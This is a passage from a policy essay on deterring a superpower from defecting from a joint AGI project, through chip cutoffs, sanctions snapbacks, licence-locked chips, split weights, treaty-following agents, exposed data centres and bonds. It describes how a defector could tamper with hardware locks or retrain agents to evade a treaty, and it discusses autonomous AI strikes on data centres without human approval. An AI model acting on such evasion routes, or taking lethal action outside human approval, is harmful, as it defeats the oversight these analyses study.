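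### Where the new chips would go

A cutoff is more threatening if the partners keep the chips they withhold. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, none of the new chips go to the US or China, and the partners control every existing machine outside those two countries. The partners would then match the US in computing power after just under six months. If both sides began with the same models, then after about 11 months the partners would have done as much research since the break as the US had.

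This best case leaves out several serious obstacles. American companies design nearly all of these chips and much of the software for designing new ones. TSMC has begun production in the US, which could keep some chips there. The partners would also need data centres to run the chips, since unused chips wouldn't deter anybody. The US has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI.

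The partners could instead threaten to sell the chips to China, which has more experience of building AI at this scale. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* recommends preparing for this. It predicts that American superintelligence will leave countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan far behind. It advises them to help the US compete with China in exchange for continued access to frontier AI, and to turn to China if the US refuses. On the same assumptions as before, China would catch up with the US in about six months if it got every new chip.

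Washington would have to take that possibility seriously. But the partners in a joint project would be replacing one possible dominant power with another, which they might fear more. Taiwan especially could hardly strengthen the country most likely to invade it. A limited threat, such as selling China some of the older chips, is therefore more believable than the threat that would hurt the US most.

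### Recent uses of such leverage

China's controls on rare earth exports are the clearest recent example of pressure on the US. China supplies 90 per cent of the world's processed rare earths and rare earth magnets, according to Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025). In April 2025, after the US raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets. In May, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. By July, the US had removed recent restrictions on chip design software and decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets. China announced much wider controls in October. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year.

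China has far fewer AI chips than the US, yet it made the US give way within months. But China is a nuclear power with the world's second-largest economy, and it wanted trade concessions. Asking a government to abandon AGI when it thinks it has nearly succeeded is a much larger demand. Magnets would matter more to a defector that still had to build robots and drones after developing the AI.

The Dutch government had less success in a dispute with China. In September 2025, it issued an order giving itself special powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended the order about seven weeks after issuing it. The case shows that a state with a company as valuable as ASML can still be vulnerable to losing its supply of cheap, basic chips.

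The US has also shown how quickly it can cut off its partners, perhaps without intending to go so far. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a leading American developer to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning.

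The countries that supply the chip industry have never acted together against the US in a similar way, and have mostly cooperated with it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes how the Netherlands and Japan agreed their controls on chipmaking tools with Washington. In August 2025, the EU promised to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to cooperate more closely on export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). That December, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. These arrangements would be useful against China, but a defecting US would know a great deal about its partners' supplies and might already have begun to replace those supplies.

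*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the general point that controlling a scarce supply gives a state the most power at first, before its targets stockpile, find substitutes and build their own industries. Partners that threatened a cutoff during every minor quarrel would therefore weaken a threat they might need later.

### The middle-power proposal

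*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers organise themselves before either superpower agrees to join. A middle power here is a country with no leading AI developer but enough economic or political influence to affect developers elsewhere. The paper warns that such countries may otherwise make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

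Members would sign a treaty forbidding dangerous AI research and try to force the superpowers to accept inspections. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed agreed red lines, the members would impose stronger controls, then sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would also recognise extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, so that a member could claim a right of self-defence.

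The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily have enough GDP but only about 9 per cent of the population, so they would need India or several other large countries to join. A coalition could also meet both conditions without Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands, and would then have little control over the chip supply. Adding a third condition, based on members' share of essential chip supplies, would make the threat more serious.

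The members would impose each penalty together. According to the proposal, this would spread retaliation across the coalition, and staying outside would become a greater disadvantage as the coalition grew. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other.

A critic objected that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would absorb enormous economic costs for a chance at it. With the payoffs used before (C = 1, W = 5 and F = 0.2), suppose that isolation costs a superpower K whether or not its bid succeeds, and that nobody stops the bid physically. Isolation then deters it only if its estimated chance of winning is no more than

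(0.8 + K)/4.8

If the superpower loses 0.3 from isolation, the limit rises from the earlier one in six to 23 per cent. Even if it loses 1, as much as it gets by staying within the rules, it will go ahead if it is more than 37.5 per cent sure of winning. By the proposal's own account, complete isolation may fail once superpowers believe that superintelligence is within reach.

One of its authors replied that this is why the plan includes the right of self-defence. In the worst case, economic penalties would slow the superpowers and give the middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which the author thought had a good chance of working. Slowing the superpowers is a reasonable aim, since a cutoff has a large effect over two years. The military part is much less convincing, because only a few middle powers have nuclear weapons and attacking American data centres would mean fighting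 a much stronger opponent.

Cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but the partners might lose their best tools when they needed them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. In July 2026, British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. A country that lost access to American models could use one like Kimi K3, but it would be at a disadvantage against an opponent that still had the best ones.

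The critic also warned that the US could pressure members separately and reward those that left early. The rule that members act together doesn't prevent this, because the US can still choose whom to punish. The author called this a good point, suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, and said the plan needs governments deeply convinced of the danger. A leader who expects superintelligence to end the country's independence would be hard to buy off, but would have to stay convinced while voters were losing jobs to American tariffs.

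If the US and China led a treaty, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, weaker states would not need to force both superpowers to negotiate. But the hardest question would remain, which is how to punish one of the two enforcers if it later defects. The middle-power plan might still help then if its members had already built their own coalition.

### Giving the partners a hold over the project

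To stop a host that had seized the project's data centres, the partners would need some control that the host could not remove before they used it.

Letting members with 30 per cent of the votes order a shutdown would be one way round the American veto in Forethought's draft treaty. But the other eight founders and the countries in good standing would together have only 25 per cent, so they would still need the votes of some later members. If each founder had one vote, any three of the nine could order a shutdown.

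If fewer founders are needed to order a shutdown, it is easier to stop the leader but also easier to stop the project by mistake. Suppose each of nine founders has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly wanting a shutdown, and their mistakes are independent. The yearly chance of a needless shutdown would be 37 per cent if any one founder could order it, and under 1 per cent if three had to agree. The founders would share much of their information, so the real chance of three agreeing wrongly would be higher, but requiring three would still make a needless shutdown much less likely than letting any one of them act.

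A legal right to order a shutdown is useless if the host can ignore it. Forethought suggests kill switches on American data centres as part of a deal in which allies supply chips and the US supplies access to AI. If the US ended that access, the allies could destroy the data centres. The switches would work faster than a trade embargo, provided that the US can't disable them or move its work elsewhere. The allies could also use them to threaten the US for other reasons, and the US would want the deal to prevent that.

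Forethought's second idea is to build superintelligence that refuses to help the US crush other countries. The US could still grow much richer, which might make this restriction acceptable. But the safeguard would have to survive attempts to retrain the AI, replace it or attack its data centres. Forethought concedes that proving it would survive would be like working out who would win a civil war. The US also seems unlikely to make such a promise voluntarily, because it would have to permanently give up control over its own military power.

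### What would make a weak partner's threat work

Whether weaker partners can punish the leader depends first on how long the leader needs to break out. In the earlier example, if a breakout takes 12 months on average, the others have 2.2 months to stop it, which is too short for any of the supply cutoffs to work. If it takes five years on average, they have 10.9 months. In the favourable case described above, the partners could by then have done about as much research as the leader, and could plausibly deny it a decisive advantage. Against a leader only months from success, they would need sabotage or a control already installed in its data centres.

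The weaker partners would also have to act together. A joint cutoff makes it harder for the US to replace one supplier with another, because it also closes off substitutes such as Micron's factories in Taiwan and Japan. A small group that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would affect the chip supply more than a much larger group without them, so the members don't all have to be large.

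The partners can make the most important preparations while the leader still needs their cooperation. They could deliver chips in small instalments, limit stockpiles and insist that more of the machines be installed in their own territory. If the US had 50 per cent of the world's computing power instead of 72, and the partners had 40, they could match US computing power about five weeks after a complete cutoff instead of nearly six months. They would match all the research the US had done since the break in about two and a half months instead of 11. The US would have to agree to these limits before it had AI capable enough to let it refuse them.

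## Making punishment automatic or handing it to someone else

Members that expect to be tempted to forgive a defector can try to give up that option beforehand. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why having fewer options can strengthen a threat. A government will discount a punishment that its partners could call off, because it can hope to bargain its way out. If its partners have visibly lost the power to call it off, the government can avoid punishment only by not defecting. Members don't need to do this if they have a renegotiation-proof punishment, which they would want to carry out anyway, but such a punishment may not always be available.

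Suppose a member sees an even chance that the others would pardon it after a failed bid and restore everything it had. Failure is then worth 0.6 on average instead of 0.2. With the other numbers as before (C = 1, W = 5 and an average breakout time of 24 months), the other members have only 2.3 months to stop the bid. Ruling out a pardon raises this back to 4.4 months. It also saves the time members would spend deciding, which took one of the three months in the earlier sabotage estimate.

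The drawback is that nobody can call off a punishment that falls on an innocent member. If monitoring wrongly accuses 2 per cent of innocent members a year, as in the earlier example, a project with nine honest members has an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. If a false alarm were as bad for a member as a failed bid, the risk over five years would lower the value of membership from 1 to about 0.92, and the longest response time that still deters defection would fall from 4.4 months to 3.9.

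That is still better than 2.3 months, so on these numbers the automatic punishment deters more even after allowing for mistakes. Automatic punishment would look much worse if a false alarm could also break up the project or start a war. Schelling suggests scaling down a threat that is too dangerous to make, for example by leaving to chance whether the punishment follows.

Members can bind themselves with an *automatic rule*, under which an event or a date triggers punishment without a new decision. They can also *delegate* the decision to someone less inclined to forgive. Schelling's examples are extortionists who hire thugs to collect their money and governments that openly appoint a commander known for his resolve.

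A *bond* is something valuable that a member puts within the others' reach and loses if it defects. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can offer a bond by committing a crime in front of the kidnapper. If the victim then talked, the kidnapper could ruin him by revealing the crime.

### Sanctions that return by default

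The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an unusually strong automatic rule, known as the snapback. Any party to the deal could report Iran to the UN Security Council for a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran, because the vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, which any permanent member could veto.

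The procedure worked as designed once Britain, France and Germany triggered it by reporting Iran to the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the Council's 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

By then, more than six years had passed since Iran first exceeded the deal's limits. The rule had taken away the Council's power to block sanctions, but each party could still choose not to start the procedure, and the Europeans spent years trying to revive the deal instead. They acted partly because the right to restore the sanctions would have expired on 18 October. The US had tried to start the procedure in 2020, but 13 of the other 14 Council members said it no longer could because it had left the deal in 2018.

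The renewed UN sanctions had modest effects. Iran's currency fell to a record low, and the European Union restored its own sanctions. But Russia and China refused to recognise the UN measures, and American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of world trade. In November, Iran ended an inspection agreement it had made with the International Atomic Energy Agency in September.

### Deficit rules and trade retaliation

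Under the European Union's original deficit rules, members promised to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP, but a member that broke the limit could be fined only if finance ministers voted for each step towards the fine. In November 2003, the ministers declined to take the next step against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, and ministers from other countries might one day want the same leniency. The European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedure, but ruled that it could not make them adopt the European Commission's proposals. In 2005 the members loosened the rules.

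A 2011 reform reversed the voting, so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. This in effect gave the decision to the Commission, which was also lenient. In 2016, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, but the Commission proposed fines of zero. By the end of 2025, the EU had never fined a member for an excessive deficit. It did fine Spain and Austria under the same reform for misreporting their figures, but each fine was under 30 million euros.

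The World Trade Organization (WTO) also makes punishment the default. If a country loses a dispute and doesn't change its policy, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. It gets permission unless every member objects, including the winner.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A says it lacks a procedure like the WTO's, which is supposed to settle disputes differently from how raw power would. The WTO's record only partly supports this. In 1997 the EU complained about an American tax break for exporters. It won permission for retaliation worth up to $4 billion a year and began to impose tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. Antigua and Barbuda won permission to retaliate against the US over online gambling but didn't use it, because such a small country could hardly hurt the American economy.

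The US has also shown how a powerful member can disable a body that judges it. It blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now avoid punishment by appealing, because the appeal can't be heard.

Reversing the vote removed one obstacle in each case, but the outcome then depended on whoever could still choose whether to act. The EU was willing to retaliate against the US and strong enough for its retaliation to matter, but the Commission was unwilling to fine Spain, and for years the Europeans were unwilling to report Iran. A joint AGI project should therefore let several members start the punishment, including those with the most to fear from a defector, and appoint its judges in advance and for long terms.

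Speed would be a harder problem. Even the snapback's 30 days would use up most of the 1.1 months available in the short breakout described earlier. WTO retaliation took more than six years in the tax case. It also applies only to ongoing harm, so an offender keeps its earlier gains, and for a defector from an AGI project, a few months of gains might be enough.

### Chips that stop without a licence

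Technical devices could apply a default punishment much faster. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips sealed together with a small security processor that can report or restrict what the chip does. The processor could, for example, require an operating licence, a digitally signed permission that expires unless the signers renew it. The other members could then punish a defector simply by not renewing the licences for its chips.

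If licences lasted a month, a defector caught at a random moment would have an average of half a month left on its licence. Adding the 1.5 months assumed earlier for detection gives a response time of about two months. That is fast enough to deter the medium breakout, which allows 4.4 months, but not the short one.

Whether the other members could shut down a defector's chips depends largely on whose signatures the chips need. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one signature from any of several major states could be enough, which would prevent one government from shutting down another's chips out of spite. But a major state that defected could then license its own chips. If each chip needed signatures from six of nine founders, any four founders could stop a defector by refusing to sign. Four founders could also threaten to stop the whole project unless the others met their demands, though a single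 member could not.

Licences would also help with missing chips. A member could report some chips lost and move them to a secret site, but they would be useless there if the signers stopped renewing the licences for those chips. If the chips really were lost, the accused member would give up little by agreeing to this.

Older chips without the security processor would keep working. If the world's computing power doubles every seven months and every new chip has the lock, chips without it would provide about 9 per cent of computing power after two years and under 1 per cent after four. A lock introduced shortly before a breakout would therefore achieve much less than one introduced several years earlier.

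A government could also try to break the locks on chips in its possession, or tamper with them at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If testers examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each build a security processor for the same device, and the device would shut down if the processors disagreed.

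### Which hardware design gives a defector the smaller lead

The same hardware can support two different kinds of agreement. Under a verification agreement, a member's chips only prove to the other members what computations the chips have run. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips do not run forbidden work, and members can change the rules only by signing the change together.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a defector would usually gain a smaller lead under a verification agreement than under built-in rules, even though no member can suddenly abandon built-in rules. When the others discover a breach of a verification agreement, they can immediately use their own chips without restriction. If a member secretly finds a way round built-in rules, the others' chips stay locked until they find one too, and the defector could refuse to sign any change that would unlock them.

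They support this with a model of two states. Staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, which is also worth nothing. If the first state to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability q, the agreement is stable when

W(1 − d)q < 1

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as q is below 0.74. Nearly immediate detection would keep q close to one half. A slower response lets the defector build a lead, which raises q, so the choice of hardware matters.

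The result depends heavily on the prize for winning, W, being modest. If W is 2, q has to be below 0.56. If W is 5, as in the bond calculations below, even immediate detection isn't enough unless the chance of catastrophe is above 60 per cent. Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which can make defection more tempting than their model implies.

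They make an exception for cases where a very short breach could bring a decisive advantage. Built-in rules would then be better because the other members would have no time to respond. In 2025 they thought such a breach implausible if verification was almost immediate, since the defector would have to win within hours. Verification agreements can also unravel suddenly, because every member still has chips that it can turn to dangerous work the same day.

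Their argument also assumes the injured side can race. Many members of a joint project would have few chips of their own and gain little from being free to use them. For these members, a lock on the leader's chips could be more useful than a fast report that the leader had defected.

### Split models and treaty-following agents

The founders can apply the same idea to a model by splitting its encrypted weights as described earlier. Any four of the nine can then block a defector by withholding their parts. This protection ends once someone obtains the complete unencrypted weights, and it doesn't prevent a defector from training another model.

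*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that follow their government's instructions unless these would breach a particular treaty. The article calls this a "self-executing commitment mechanism", because the government wouldn't need to decide each time whether to comply. It could also make monitoring less intrusive, since inspectors could check how the agents work instead of tracking everything a state does with them.

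Such agents could make a breakout slower as well as harder to order. If AI did most of a country's research and its agents wouldn't work on a forbidden model, the government would have to use human researchers or build new agents first. In principle, a treaty could also require agents to carry out sanctions, since the article considers treaties that compel actions as well as treaties that forbid them.

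The defector could get around treaty-following agents because it controls the computers. It could retrain the agents, replace them or give them instructions that hid the purpose of the work. The article leaves open whether such agents are technically feasible, how they should interpret a treaty and who answers for their mistakes. An agent that looked for loopholes on its government's behalf would follow the treaty's text but defeat its purpose. For now, treaty-following agents are a less reliable basis for punishment than chip licences, which don't require a machine to understand a treaty.

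### Data centres within a rival's reach

Under Plan A, American companies would build almost all their data centres in Mongolia, near China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, near the US. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If China caught the US cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the US could do the same to China's.

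*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of the plan, defends putting the data centres close to the rival. It argues that if they were far away, the two countries would be more likely to fight over them, and one might succeed in defending its own. The machines might also be left intact because they were too difficult to destroy. With a rival close by, the owner could wreck its machines as it withdrew, without anyone bombing them. Both countries would then fall back on chips in "cold storage", divided roughly as they were before the deal.

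The same post cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. The arrangement is therefore meant both to deter a breakdown and to limit the damage from one. It could be useful even if the threat failed to deter, as long as somebody carried out the threat.

Forethought doubts that any country would carry out the punishment. Under nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because its rival would retaliate. Under Plan A, punishing a defector means attacking it, so the same fear of retaliation would discourage the punishment. If the US broke the deal, China could either destroy both countries' data centres or keep its own and join the race. To stop the defector from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up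 most of the economy.

China would also lose ground relative to the US. In the scenario, the US has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent, but the chips in cold storage are still split in the old proportions, with 80 per cent for the US and 8 per cent for China. Mutual destruction would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. This would give the US a reason to set off the destruction even without a breach, if it cared more about its lead than about the lost wealth.

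The harm that destruction does to the other members also raises the standard of proof. In the earlier example, a strike harmed them a tenth as much as being overtaken, so a 10 per cent suspicion of defection was enough. If the punishment harmed them six tenths as much, they would need to be more than 60 per cent sure.

They might have very little time to become sure. Under Plan A, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled takeoff about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that a takeoff that would have lasted a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If the takeoff were the whole breakout, the response-time formula would give the others less than three days in 2033 and less than three hours in 2040.

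Forethought therefore suggests that, as computing power grows, highly reliable AI systems might have to bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval. If each of two countries faced a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of destroying both countries' data centres by mistake within ten years would be 33 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, each country would have to average no more than about one false alarm in 2,000 years.

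Other critics worry about who else might set off the destruction. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres encourage seizure and pre-emptive attack, since each side may want to act before it loses its own. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. The critic of the AI Futures Project who cited the WTO suggests that China would also fear that an unstable American president could cripple its economy quickly and without bloodshed.

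More members would complicate the arrangement further. In an example by Forethought, Europe catches up and places some data centres near the US and some near China. Neither superpower alone could then stop a European breakout, and each would have to trust the other to destroy its share of the data centres. If China and Europe defected together, the US might be unable to stop them.

Members could reduce the danger by automating only a reversible step. An alarm could suspend the accused member's chip licences for 30 days while people decided whether to punish it more severely. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent a year, an innocent member would lose on average under 0.2 per cent of its computing time. If the accused member's data centres kept drawing full power after the licences lapsed, the others would have good evidence that it had tampered with the locks. That would be a much clearer reason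 to destroy the data centres than a dispute over a research result, though it might still come too late in a takeoff of less than a day.

### How much a bond adds

A data centre within a rival's reach is also a bond, because its owner loses it by cheating. The response-time formula can show how much a bond adds to a threat. Suppose a member posts a bond worth 1 to it, as much as membership itself, and the others destroy the bond as soon as a breach begins. A winning defector then ends up with 4 instead of 5, and a failed one with −0.8 instead of 0.2. The longest response time that deters becomes

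τ = 24 ln[(4 + 0.8)/(4 − 1)] = 11.3 months

Without the bond, it was 4.4 months. A penalty of 1 that only a failed defector pays would raise it to 8.9 months. The bond deters more because the defector loses it even if the bid succeeds. The bond has the same effect as raising the value of membership by 1, but the other members don't pay for it.

The other members can't destroy the bond until they notice the breach. If the defector wins before they do, it keeps both the bond and the prize. The table shows how the advantage shrinks as detection takes longer, with each figure still counted from the first day of the breach.

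| When the others destroy the bond | Longest response time that deters |
|---|---|
| At the start of the breach | 11.3 months |
| After 1.5 months | 10.8 months |
| After 3 months | 10.4 months |
| After 6 months | 9.6 months |
| Only when they stop the bid | 8.9 months |

A large enough bond could deter even a defector that nobody could stop. If membership is worth 1 and the prize is worth 5, the bond would have to be worth 4 if the other members destroyed it immediately, and about 4.3 if they took 1.5 months to notice the breach. Few governments would put so much at risk, and a prize worth 20 would require a bond worth at least 19.

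The bond must also matter to a winner. A state with a decisive advantage might easily replace lost data centres or money. If losing the bond reduced a winner's payoff by only 0.2 but a failed defector's by 1, the longest response time would be 9.3 months even if the bond were destroyed immediately.

Confiscating the bond would give the other members a reason to carry out the punishment, because they would keep the proceeds. But a defector that won decisively could demand its property back, which it couldn't do if they had destroyed it. The members could keep the parts of the bond that are useful to them and destroy machines that would help the defector's programme.

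Members should also state in advance which actions would make a member lose its bond. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Western governments could freeze much of its reserves. The reserves worked poorly as a bond, perhaps partly because no agreement had made clear that Russia would lose access to them if it invaded. Clear conditions would also protect a member from partners who might use its bond to extract unrelated concessions.

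The strongest members would have to post the largest bonds. A member that needs an average of 12 months to break out leaves the others only 2.2 months to respond. To give them 4.4 months, it would have to post a bond of about 0.67, again assuming immediate destruction. A member that needs an average of six months would have to post about 1.7 to give them the same time. The others would have to collect these bonds well before the leader came that close to breaking out, while it still needed the project enough to agree.
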